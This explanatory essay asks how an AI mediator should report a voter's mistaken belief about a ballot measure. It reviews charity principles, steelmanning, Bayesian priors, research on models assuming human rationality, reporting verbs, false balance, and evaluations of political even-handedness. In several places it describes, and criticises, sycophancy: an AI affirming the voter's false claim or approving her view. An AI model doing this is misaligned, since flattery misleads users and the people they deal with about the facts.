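They did measure both kinds of answer for another method, which reduced the model's attention to the user's claim while it wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of false beliefs that the model acknowledged from 59% to 71%. When asked whether the claim was true, the model rejected 80% of false claims, down from 83%. The gain outweighs the loss, but the method had little effect on eight of the other nine models and made the smallest Llama model worse at both tasks.

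## How should a system describe a belief it thinks is false?

An accurate description of a mistaken belief includes the mistake, along with whatever reasons the holder has for it. A system can fail at this by making the belief sound more foolish or selfish than it is, or by replacing it with a better belief that the holder doesn't have. Suppose the voter tells an AI mediator, "Measure 4 will put my income tax up. It was in the leaflet, and I can't afford it." The mediator could describe her view to a neighbour who supports the measure in any of these ways:

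- Uncharitable: "She claims that Measure 4 will raise her income tax, a talking point from a leaflet, because she doesn't want to pay for schools."
- Over-charitable: "She is concerned that borrowing for school repairs could strain the state's finances and eventually lead to higher taxes."
- Accurate: "She believes that Measure 4 will raise her income tax, which she read in a leaflet, and she says she can't afford it."

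In the uncharitable report, the system invents a motive for her, and in the over-charitable one it replaces her mistake with an argument about debt that she never made. The neighbour might answer that argument with figures on the state's credit rating, and they would never find out that they disagree about what the measure does, which they could settle in a minute by reading the ballot text.

The accurate report doesn't show whether she is right, so the mediator should add that the measure doesn't change income tax. It would be sycophantic to write instead that she "rightly points out" the tax rise, or to tell her that her concern was valid. Charity affects which belief the system attributes to her, while sycophancy affects what the system says about the truth or about its approval of her. The two are easy to confuse because an over-charitable report also tends to sound approving.

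### Principles of charity

Philosophers developed the principle of charity for a more basic problem, how anyone works out what a speaker means. A listener needs some idea of what the speaker believes to interpret the words, but the words are the main evidence of those beliefs. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson proposed that listeners start by assuming that speakers are mostly consistent and, in the listener's view, mostly right. In his example, a companion watches a ketch sail by and calls it a yawl, a slightly different kind of boat. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently rather than mistaking one boat for the other. In the same way, the voter might say "income tax" when she means taxes in general.

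Davidson's principle applies to a person's beliefs as a whole. To be wrong about Measure 4, the voter has to be right about many other things, such as what a ballot is and who collects taxes, but it doesn't follow that any particular belief of hers is true. A system that applied the principle one belief at a time would make the egocentric error again. Because it thinks the measure doesn't change income tax, it would conclude that she thinks so too.

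Richard Grandy proposed a *principle of humanity* in 1973 to deal with understandable mistakes. On his view, an interpreter should assume that other people's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world in much the same way as the interpreter's own. Suppose Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man he can see is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. In the garden, where Paul hasn't been, a philosopher is drinking a real martini. An interpreter who only wanted Paul to be right would take him to mean the man in the garden. Grandy preferred to take Paul to be mistaken about the man he can see, because he could explain that mistake but couldn't explain how Paul would know about the man in the garden.

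The voter's situation is like Paul's. She read in a leaflet that her tax would go up and had no particular reason to doubt it, and many people in her place would have believed it too. The principle of humanity therefore supports the accurate report, which includes both her false belief and its source.

In his 2013 book *Intuition Pumps*, Dennett gives advice on how to criticise someone, which he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Dennett says a critic should first restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that the person thanks the critic and wishes they had put it that way themselves. The critic should then list points of agreement and mention anything they have learned before starting to criticise.

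These rules are good manners in a debate, and they stop a critic from attacking a position nobody holds. But the first is a risky standard for a belief report. The voter might thank the mediator for the argument about the state's finances and wish she had thought of it. Since she hadn't, her thanks would not show that the report was accurate. The mediator would need to ask whether she had believed this beforehand.

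### Should one improve the other side's argument?

*Steelmanning* means stating the strongest case for a position, whether or not its holders argue that way. The name comes from the straw man, a weak version of an argument that is easy to refute. People often recommend steelmanning as the fair way to argue. But in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Bensinger (2022) argued that it should be an occasional tool, and that people should mostly try to pass an Ideological Turing Test, which means stating an opposing view as well as its holders do.

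Bensinger's best argument is that what a person believes is a question of fact. A listener who replaces a mistaken belief with a more sensible one gets the answer wrong, and will then find it harder to notice the mistake or to understand what the person does next. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, who finds that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resemble his actual views. Bensinger objects even more strongly to the word "charity", because people use it both for being friendly and for having accurate beliefs about others. To keep these separate, he suggests practising one without the other, for example by being nice to someone while attributing a less plausible claim to them. He does endorse "non-uncharitableness", which means correcting for the tendency to think too badly of political enemies.

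Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, replied that people usually argue to find out about the world and are less interested in what others believe about it. If a flawed criticism of his ideas would expose a real weakness once repaired, he learns about the weakness only by repairing it. Programmers often do the same when they accept a colleague's suggestion with changes. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass an Ideological Turing Test first, since that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes. Davis admits that an attempted steelman can be worse than the original argument. He would ask for a restatement when that happens, or when someone keeps misrepresenting him.

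Steelmanning and the Ideological Turing Test are suited to different activities. One commenter on Davis's essay proposed using steelmanning for positions and the Ideological Turing Test for people, especially people one has to negotiate with. *In favor of steelmanning*, a post from 2023, gives an imagined example in which the author is sad and doesn't like dogs much, and a friend says that a dog would help. Most of the friend's reasons are unconvincing, but one is that a dog lying nearby makes the house feel less empty, and the author realises that a cat would do that too. This is a good use of the friend's argument, but "my friend thinks I should get a cat" would misreport the friend's view.

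A mediator that describes the voter to her neighbour is reporting on a person, so Bensinger's advice applies. But if the neighbour asks whether Measure 4 is a good idea, the mediator should look for the best arguments on each side. These can include arguments nobody in the dispute has thought of, as long as the mediator doesn't attribute them to the voter.

### Charity as a prior

Bayes' rule makes the difference between a reasonable amount of charity and too much more exact:

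P(belief | words) ∝ P(words | belief) × P(belief).

The left side is the probability that someone holds a belief, given what they said. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so we multiply the two terms on the right for each possible belief, then scale the results to add up to 100%. The last term is the *prior*, the probability of the belief before the person spoke. The other is the *likelihood*, the probability of the words if the person held that belief. Charity raises the prior of sensible beliefs.

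Suppose the voter had said only, "Measure 4 means higher taxes." She might mean that the measure itself raises income tax, which is a mistake. She might mean that the state will have to raise taxes later to repay the loan, which is a reasonable prediction. Or she might know that the measure leaves income tax alone and be using taxes as an excuse, because she opposes spending on schools. Suppose people in these positions would use her words 40%, 10% and 20% of the time respectively. A survey of the measure's opponents has found that 50% are making the mistake, 30% are worried about the loan and 20% are making excuses. Here is the result with those priors and with two others:

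| Prior (mistake / loan / excuse) | Mistake | Loan | Excuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the survey: 50 / 30 / 20 | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Very charitable: 5 / 90 / 5 | 17% | 75% | 8% |
| Cynical: 10 / 10 / 80 | 19% | 5% | 76% |

Each prior leads to a different conclusion from the same sentence. With the survey's figures, the mistake gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, the loan 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the excuse 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the mistake accounts for 74% of the total. The very charitable prior leads the system to the loan, which is a more respectable belief but probably not hers. That prior is too charitable because it gives the mistake a low probability when half the opponents have made it. The same prior would be right for a group of opponents who were nearly all worried about debt.

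The mediator can also ask her when her taxes would go up. Suppose she answers, "In April, on my payslip", and that people making the mistake would say this 50% of the time, people worried about the loan 2%, and people making excuses 20%. Under the very charitable prior, her answer raises the probability of the mistake from 17% to 72%, which corrects most of the prior's error. Under the cynical prior, the probability of the mistake rises only to 38%, and the excuse remains the most likely explanation at 61%, because someone making excuses might also invent a date. Almost anything a person says in their own defence is compatible with bad faith, which is a good reason to be slow to suspect it.

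A system that refuses on principle to attribute obvious mistakes to people in effect gives those mistakes a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can change. It would therefore keep misreporting the beliefs of someone who had made such a mistake, however plainly she explained them.

Sycophancy is not part of this calculation. A sycophantic system could correctly conclude that she thinks the measure raises income tax and then tell her that it does, or that she has understood it better than most people. It could also be both uncharitable and sycophantic, congratulating her on refusing to waste money on schools when she has nothing against schools. A system could be charitable without being sycophantic by telling her, "Anyone who trusted that leaflet would think so, but the leaflet is wrong."

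### Do language models assume that people are rational?

The likelihood can also contain an assumption about people, which matters when the evidence is something they did. A standard model of choice gives the probability that a person picks option j as

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ),

where Uⱼ is how much the person values option j, and the sum is over all the options. People usually pick what they value most, but not always. Suppose the voter likes the idea of repairing the schools and values it at 2, while keeping things as they are is worth 0. If she knew that the measure left her tax alone, she would vote against it only 12% of the time. If she thought it would cost her 4 in tax, a yes vote would be worth −2 to her, and she would vote against it 88% of the time.

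If a system assumes that a voter is well informed, it will find her "no" vote on school repairs hard to explain unless she dislikes school repairs. The assumption is generous, but here it leads to an unflattering and false conclusion about her values.

Early evidence suggested that language models assume people are more rational than they are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. They defined the rational choice as the gamble with the higher expected value, the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. Across 9,831 problems, people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with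 the rule and 0.61 with people's choices. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices, its predictions were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

Without reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of just 0.28 with the rule and 0.48 with people's choices. Letting the model reason first made it somewhat better at predicting people's choices, but much more likely to predict that people would follow the rule.

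Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. The models read about people choosing among sets of sweets and judged which choices showed the strongest liking for a particular sweet. For example, taking a sweet when two others were on offer is better evidence than taking it when it was the only option. With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, and both were close to what a model of rational choice predicts. People evidently also assume that others act rationally, though they often don't themselves.

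The neighbour is unlikely to notice if an account makes the voter seem more rational than she is, because it would match what the neighbour expects of people in general. The voter herself is much better able to notice.

Later studies mostly agree, though they test different things. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best choice about 33. But if everyone worked that out, the best choice would be 22, and so on down to 0, which perfectly rational players would choose. Real people stop well short of that. In a 1995 experiment, nobody chose 0 and only 6% chose a number below 10, so a player who expects perfect logic from others will lose.

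Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, played against opponents described as the groups in such experiments. They treated their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do, and often lost by playing "too smart", according to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*. Alekseenko and colleagues caution that this isn't true of every game, as other researchers found models less sophisticated than people in one about requesting money. The five models also weren't perfectly rational, because they failed to recognise that 0 can never lose to another number in the two-player version of their game.

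Researchers who use models as stand-ins for human participants have had a similar problem. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the models reproduced the direction of several human biases in business decisions, but the simulated participants were more rational on average than real ones. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews strategic games and concludes that the differences between models and people have persisted across model generations and prompting methods.

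Context can affect models' own choices, so it would be too simple to conclude that models are rational and expect everyone else to be. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 recent models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, choose between a cheaper product and a better, more expensive one. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade rather than a routine errand. Context sways people in this way too. According to the theory the researchers tested, this happens because people start to care more about quality and less about price, but the models showed both changes in only 26% of cases.

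Sun and colleagues studied the models' own choices, not their predictions about people. Rerunning Liu and colleagues' prediction task on current models would be more informative, but nobody seems to have done it. None of these studies is about political beliefs either. They make it plausible that a model would present the voter's reasoning as neater than it is, but they don't show how often this happens.

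### Choosing the words

A system can identify the right belief and still distort it in the writing. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, list 38 techniques by which an apparently neutral answer can favour one political side. One is the choice of reporting verb. If supporters of a measure "note" things while opponents "claim" them, a reader learns whom to trust without seeing any evidence. Common verbs suggest different things about whether the voter is right:

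| Report | What it suggests about the tax rise |
| --- | --- |
| She points out (or notes, or admits) that the measure raises income tax | It is real |
| She says (or believes) that the measure raises income tax | Little either way |
| She claims (or insists) that the measure raises income tax | It is doubtful |
| She worries that the measure could raise income tax | It is possible, and she isn't sure |

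"Points out" is factive, like "realise", so it would wrongly imply that her belief is true. "Worries" is also wrong, because she is sure. A system may choose it as the kinder word, since it turns a false statement about the measure into a true one about her feelings.

"Says" and "believes" are the safest verbs. "Says" reports only a person's words, so it is better when she may not mean them, and "believes" is better when there is evidence that she does. Even "thinks" can hint that someone is mistaken, so a mediator should use the same verb for both sides.

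Phan and colleagues compiled their list as a guide for models that grade other models' answers. They did not test how much each technique influences readers, so the list is better used as a checklist than as proof that a single use of the word "claims" changes anyone's mind.

Reports about what groups believe need numbers as well as verbs. "Opponents believe that Measure 4 raises income tax" gives no proportion, and a reader could take it to mean nearly all of them. "Some opponents" conveys too little, because it is true of almost any opinion. Two people at a rally who want to close the public schools are enough to make "some opponents want to close the public schools" true. Phan and colleagues use the term "nut-picking" for presenting such people as typical. "Most" is better defined, since it means more than half, but a system should use it only if it has a survey or something comparable,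 in which case it may as well give the figure.

A summary that combines several majority opinions can describe only a minority of the group. Suppose that 60% of opponents think the measure raises income tax, 60% think the schools wasted their last grant, and 60% think the state already borrows too much. A summary of the typical opponent would probably include all three opinions, but if they are unrelated, only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of opponents hold them all. A survey figure for the group is also only a prior for any one member, so it would be a mistake to tell the neighbour that the voter thinks the state borrows too much just because most people on her side do.

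### Corrections and false balance

A correction works best in a separate sentence, in the system's own voice, after a complete report of the belief: "She believes that Measure 4 will raise her income tax. The ballot text leaves income tax unchanged and pays for the repairs by borrowing." A reader can then see what she thinks and what is wrong with it. "She has mistaken concerns about the measure's costs" is shorter but leaves unclear whether she is wrong about the tax, the loan or the price of the repairs. This order also follows Dennett's rule of restating a view before criticizing it.

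Phan and colleagues warn against using "but" to undercut a point right after making it. This seems harmless on a settled matter of fact, as in "She thinks it raises income tax, but it doesn't." It is a problem on questions of value. "She thinks the state should not take on more debt, but the schools need repairs" gives supporters of more debt the last word on a question the system should not decide in passing.

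If the voter is going to send a statement to her neighbour, the mediator should tell her about the ballot text first. She may decide to drop the point about income tax and keep another objection, and she would probably rather hear about the mistake from the mediator than from the neighbour. If she keeps the tax point, the mediator can pass on her view as she holds it and show them both the correction. The drawback is that telling her influences the belief the mediator is supposed to report, so it should report her current view and not attribute the earlier one to her.

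A description that leaves out the correction can mislead readers while appearing neutral. "Opponents say that Measure 4 raises income tax, and supporters say that it doesn't" reports both beliefs fairly, but it suggests that the question is open when it isn't. This is *false balance*, or giving unequal claims equal weight. One commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an online essay about an early version of OpenAI's rules, recommended that models avoid it by separating facts from values. For Measure 4, a model would state what the measure does to income tax, then describe the disagreement about borrowing without declaring a winner.

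Many disputes are harder to classify. Whether the repairs will save money in the long run is a factual question, but the answer depends on forecasts, and economists might reasonably disagree. Here a system should say how strong the evidence is for each side, which is harder than correcting the belief or declining to correct it.

The mediator should apply the same standard of correction to both sides, even if the number of corrections differs. If the neighbour believes that the state can borrow the money without paying interest, the mediator should correct that too. If opponents have made three factual errors and supporters have made one, an even-handed mediator would correct all four. It could make the numbers equal only by ignoring two of the opponents' errors or inventing two for the supporters.

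### Reporting, arguing and judging

How charitable an answer should be also depends on what the user has asked for. These three requests are about the same measure but need different answers:

| Request | What the answer should match | Whether to improve the argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "What does she think of Measure 4?" | Her belief, including any mistake | No |
| "Make the case against Measure 4." | The strongest honest case | Yes |
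| "Does Measure 4 raise income tax?" | The ballot text | There is no argument to improve |

An honest case against Measure 4 would leave out the income tax claim, because it is false, and would probably focus on debt. It could therefore omit the main reason half the opponents are against the measure. That is fine as long as the answer's title is "the case against Measure 4" and not "what opponents think".

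Developers publish rules for such requests but don't always distinguish between them. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists its headings, including assuming an objective point of view, presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and not lying. Roughly, the first applies to judging a belief, the second to reporting it or arguing for it, and the third to all three. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully without promoting an agenda.

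OpenAI explains that different models can interpret the Spec differently, and gives as an example the instruction to "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum." A model could follow that instruction by writing what most holders of a view would say, or by writing something much better. OpenAI has continued to revise the Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow it.

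Anthropic's rules for Claude Opus 4.7 are more specific about arguing. Phan and colleagues reproduce them from the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. If a user asks for an argument for a position, Claude should give the best case that the position's defenders would give, even if it strongly disagrees, and should present that case as theirs. It should refuse only if the position is very extreme, and should end with opposing views or factual disputes, even when it agrees with the argument. If someone asks for its own opinion on a live political question, it may decline and give a fair and accurate overview of existing positions instead.

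"The best case defenders would give" is a compromise between Bensinger and Davis, because the argument has to be strong but also one that real defenders would make. Presenting it as other people's case also attributes beliefs to them. If Claude invented a better argument against Measure 4 and introduced it with "opponents would argue", it would misreport them in the same way as the over-charitable mediator. The prompt works as intended only if the model has accurate information about which arguments the defenders actually use.

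Phan and colleagues measured the prompt's effect by giving Claude Opus 4.7 matched requests about 50 pairs of political subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, with and without these instructions. GPT-5.5 graded the answers. The instructions raised the score for treating the two sides alike from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered the score for helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%, leaving the average of the two almost unchanged.

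The fall in helpfulness looks worse than it is, because the requests were one-sided, such as "Argue that gun control is wrong", and the grading instructions penalised answers that discussed opposing views at length. Claude's system prompt includes an instruction to present opposing views, so the model lost marks partly for following it. The gain in equal treatment is more meaningful, although only one grader measured it. But the test consisted entirely of requests to argue for or against something, so a model could do well on it and still tell the neighbour that the voter is worried about the state's finances.

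## How can one tell whether an account of someone's belief is right?

Unlike Sally, a real voter comes without a story that settles what she believes, so anyone checking an account of her belief has to compare it with something else. Researchers and developers have mainly used four checks, and a wrong account can pass any of them:

| Check | What counts as the right answer | A wrong account that can pass |
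| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | Holders take the account for one of their own | Familiar slogans that leave out the main belief |
| Survey | The share of a group that gives each answer | The right percentages with the wrong reasons |
| Holder's verdict | What the holder approves or corrects | A flattering version of the belief |
| Paired prompts | The system's answer to the opposite request | Equally bad accounts of both sides |

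### Passing for a member of the other side

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test in 2011. Its premise is that someone who understands an opposing view should be able to state it so well that its holders can't tell the writer is an outsider. The name refers to Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human.

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a case from 1978. Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs, posed as a white supremacist on the phone and persuaded local Ku Klux Klan members to let him join. By the end of his investigation, they wanted him to run the chapter.

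The psychologist Adam Mastroianni and two colleagues ran a written version in 2019 with 902 Democrats and Republicans. They randomly assigned each person to write at least 100 words beginning either "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because", so about half of the writers were pretending. The researchers offered a bonus to any writer who convinced most readers. Another 746 partisans then read 16 statements each and guessed which were real, also for a bonus.

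The readers did no better than chance at telling real statements from fake ones, even when the statements were supposedly from their own party. Their mistake was mostly to believe fake statements. The fakes sounded as partisan as the real statements, and strong partisans were as good at faking as moderates.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, tested single arguments instead of whole statements. They recruited 600 people in the UK, 100 from each side of three disputes: Brexit, Covid-19 vaccination and veganism. Each person gave three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people, who did not know who had written these reasons, used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed with them.

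An imitation met the *absolute* criterion if a real holder of the view chose "agree" or "strongly agree". It met the *relative* criterion if its rating was at least as high as the average, rounded to the nearest point, that holders gave to reasons from their own side.

| Imitation | Passed (absolute) | Passed (relative) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vegans imitating non-vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans imitating vegans | 71% | 71% |
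| Vaccine supporters imitating opponents | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents imitating supporters | 54% | 54% |
| Leavers imitating Remainers | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers imitating Leavers | 44% | 66% |

The first row shows how much the criterion matters. Non-vegans were lukewarm about every argument, including those from their own side, which they rated 4.49 on average. That rounds to 4, "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan could pass by writing something non-vegans merely didn't disagree with.

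Brand and colleagues concluded that people on opposite sides understand each other fairly well, but someone can agree with an argument without recognising it as their own reason. The researchers also edited the arguments before anyone rated them, putting them in the first person and removing insults. One participant had written that vaccine opponents were idiots who expected to become magnetic, and the raters read "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me". Without these changes, raters could easily have spotted the imitations, but the changes also removed the most obvious signs of contempt, which is one of the things that makes an account of someone's belief uncharitable.

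If passing reflected understanding, people who often discuss a topic with opponents should do better, but Brand and colleagues found no sign of this. Those who passed did think slightly better of the other side. In the Brexit group, for example, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed.

The results for Democrats and Republicans have a different weakness in that the readers may have been poor judges. Lasso regression, a statistical method that picks out the most informative features of a text, distinguished real statements from fake ones about 70% of the time, so the fakes differed from the real statements in ways that people missed. A language model might be no better as a judge, since GPT-4 mistook even more of the fakes for real statements than people did when the researchers tested it in 2024.

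One reader of Experimental History objected that anybody can write "I am a Republican", and that writing a paragraph isn't very different. In Turing's test, the judge can ask questions. Stallworth had to keep up his act in conversation, but the writers in 2019 could choose what to say and then stop.

This objection is stronger for a language model, because pretraining trains it to imitate authors. A model could easily write, "I'm voting against Measure 4 because the government wastes enough of our money already," and most opponents would probably take the writer for one of their own. But the sentence leaves out income tax, which half of the opponents wrongly think the measure raises, and it doesn't show how common any belief is.

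A harder test would include questions whose answers depend on the belief, such as "Would you vote for the measure if it left income tax alone?" Someone who had only learned the slogans would have to guess. Mastroianni points out that human judges might not know which questions to ask, and may start to suspect everyone they question. Instead of relying on a judge's impressions, a tester could put the same questions to many real opponents and compare their answers with the model's.

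Imitation may still be useful as an exercise. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 people argue for their own side or the opposing one. Arguing the opposing side reduced animosity, and the reduction was still present about two weeks later in people who had debated, but not in those who had written. The researchers measured participants' feelings about their opponents and positions on the issue, which are separate from how accurately they described their opponents.

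### Comparing predictions with a survey

In a survey check, the system predicts what share of a group agrees with a statement, and the tester compares the prediction with the survey result. Suppose the system predicts that 70% of Measure 4's opponents and 10% of its supporters agree that the state wastes most of what it spends on schools. In the survey, 40% of opponents and 20% of supporters agree.

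The *signed error* is the predicted share minus the actual share. Here the system overstated how common the belief is among opponents by 30 percentage points (+30) and understated it among supporters by 10 (−10). Because errors with opposite signs offset each other when averaged, the average signed error is only +10 points, while the average error ignoring signs is 20.

The *gap ratio* compares the predicted difference between the groups with the real one:

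(70 − 10) / (40 − 20) = 3.

If the ratio of the described difference to the real difference is 3, the system has described the two sides as three times as far apart as they are. A ratio of 1 is correct, a ratio between 0 and 1 understates the difference, and a negative ratio means that the system got the sides the wrong way round. The measure is unreliable when the real difference is close to zero, because even a small error then produces a very large ratio.

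The *Brier score*, which comes from weather forecasting, applies to predictions about individuals. It is the average of (f − o)², where f is the predicted probability that a person agrees, and o is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Lower is better. If the system gives everyone in a group the same probability f, and a share p of the group actually agrees, the score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

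The first term on the right is the squared error in the predicted share. The second remains even if the prediction is perfect, because members of the group disagree with each other. For opponents, the score is 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33, and for supporters it is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. If the groups are the same size, the overall score is 0.25. Here is how some other predictions would have done:

| Prediction (opponents / supporters) | Average error, ignoring signs | Gap ratio | Brier score |
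| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% / 10% | 20 points | 3 | 0.25 |
| 50% / 50% | 20 points | 0 | 0.25 |
| 60% / 40% | 20 points | 1 | 0.24 |
| 30% / 30% | 10 points | 0 | 0.21 |
| 40% / 20% (correct) | 0 points | 1 | 0.20 |

The system had the same average error and Brier score as one that answers "50%" about everybody. The gap ratio distinguishes them because the system exaggerates the disagreement between the groups, while answering "50%" erases it. But a prediction of 60% and 40% gets a perfect gap ratio despite being 20 points too high for both groups. A tester should therefore report the signed error for each group along with the ratio.

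The reliability of these measures depends on the survey's accuracy. If the survey reached 400 opponents, its figure of 40% has a margin of error of about five points, so a prediction of 43% might be closer to the true figure than it appears. The system's training data may also include a published poll, in which case a new survey would be a better test.

The choice of questions has a larger effect. Experimental History objects that researchers who study how parties misperceive each other tend to pick questions on which they expect big errors. Someone who wanted to show that the parties understand each other could probably do so by picking different questions. Nobody can sample randomly from all possible questions, so an average error describes performance only on the questions asked.

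People also use surveys to express their feelings. A partisan who says that the other side holds some monstrous opinion may only mean that she dislikes them. The same can happen when people describe their own beliefs. An opponent of Measure 4 might tick "raises income tax" without having thought about it, because it is the most negative option. If a system correctly predicted her answer and reported it as her belief, the report would be wrong.

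### Asking the people described

A voter can judge for herself whether a paragraph about her is fair. A survey can't show that, even if it shows that 50% of opponents believe something. The largest study of such judgements, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), asked people on both sides of political questions what they thought of AI answers.

The study defines a neutral answer by how much each of the two sides approves of it. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The neutral answer is the answer on the frontier with the smallest difference |s₁ − s₂|. Without the frontier requirement, an answer that both sides strongly and equally disapproved of would count as neutral.

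Stray and colleagues chose 20 American disputes mainly about values, such as abortion and school vouchers, and took 200 questions about them from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced one, with a short paragraph from each perspective. Then 7,434 people gave their positions on four of the issues and rated one answer about each, without knowing where it came from.

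| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
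| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answers lost little approval compared with answers that argued for the reader's own side, and they came closest to the study's definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues. Grok's answers also got nearly equal approval from both sides, but on all but 5% of the issues, other answers pleased both sides more. On some issues, people objected to hearing the other side at all. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion when the answer was balanced, and one participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

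Approval is not a very good measure of accuracy. Participants in the study also rated whether each answer was biased, was fair, summarised the issue well and included their own view, and all these ratings correlated strongly. People who liked an answer tended to say that it included their view, so asking "Does this represent you?" may largely measure whether they liked it.

Stray and colleagues hypothesize that people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would bring the most widely approved answers closer to the truth. Their study avoided purely factual questions. Opponents of Measure 4 might well approve of an answer that says it raises income tax, but supporters would object. The answer with the highest equal approval might then be a vague sentence about "possible effects on taxpayers" that doesn't describe what anyone believes.

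A correction is more informative than a rating because it shows what is wrong. The voter could state her view in her own words before she sees the system's account. She would then mark each claim in the account as "right", "wrong" or "I hadn't thought of that", and add anything missing. The third option is meant to catch overly charitable accounts, which she might otherwise approve because she likes the argument.

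Even so, people can accept a wrong account of their own views. Brand and colleagues cite an experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), who secretly reversed some of people's answers to a survey on moral questions. Many participants didn't notice and defended the opposite of what they had marked. A tester could check for this by adding a deliberate mistake to some of the accounts, such as a claim that the voter wants to close the public schools. If she accepts that too, her approval is weak evidence that the rest is right. The control questions in the Sally-Anne test serve the same purpose.

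### Matched requests from opposing sides

People are slow and expensive to ask, so developers also use checks that a model can score. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Both requests in a pair concern the same topic but come from opposing perspectives, for example Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. They include persuasive essays, questions about evidence, and jokes. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then looks for three things:

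- *Even-handedness*: whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- *Opposing perspectives*: whether an answer acknowledges counterarguments.
- *Refusals*: whether the model declines the request.

In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Differences of a point or so mean little at this level. In an earlier report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic noted that a small change in how the test handled unusual output formats had slightly altered older models' scores.

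Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers in the 2025 comparison, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample too. The two models agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But models can agree and still be wrong, and these two sometimes applied different standards of even-handedness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed, while Sonnet 4.5 marked such pairs down.

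Most of the test concerns American politics. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) applied a similar grading procedure to 11 models in 16 languages, using 14 topics. The grader rated 14.5% of 12,318 pairs uneven. On gender, immigration and climate change, only 60–75% of pairs were even-handed, and every model did worst on these three topics. The overall even-handed share depended heavily on the grader, ranging from 85.9% to 97.2% across three graders from different developers, but the same topics scored worst with all three.

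To study the effect of language, Amayuelas and colleagues used a separate measure: they had each model write passages for a position, against it and neutrally, then calculated where the neutral passages fell between the other two. The language of the prompt accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where the neutral passages fell, and the choice of model for only 12%. No language's neutral passages leaned the same way on every topic. A mediator that answers the voter in Spanish and her neighbour in English might therefore slant the same dispute differently for each of them, although some of the language effect could come from how the researchers translated the prompts.

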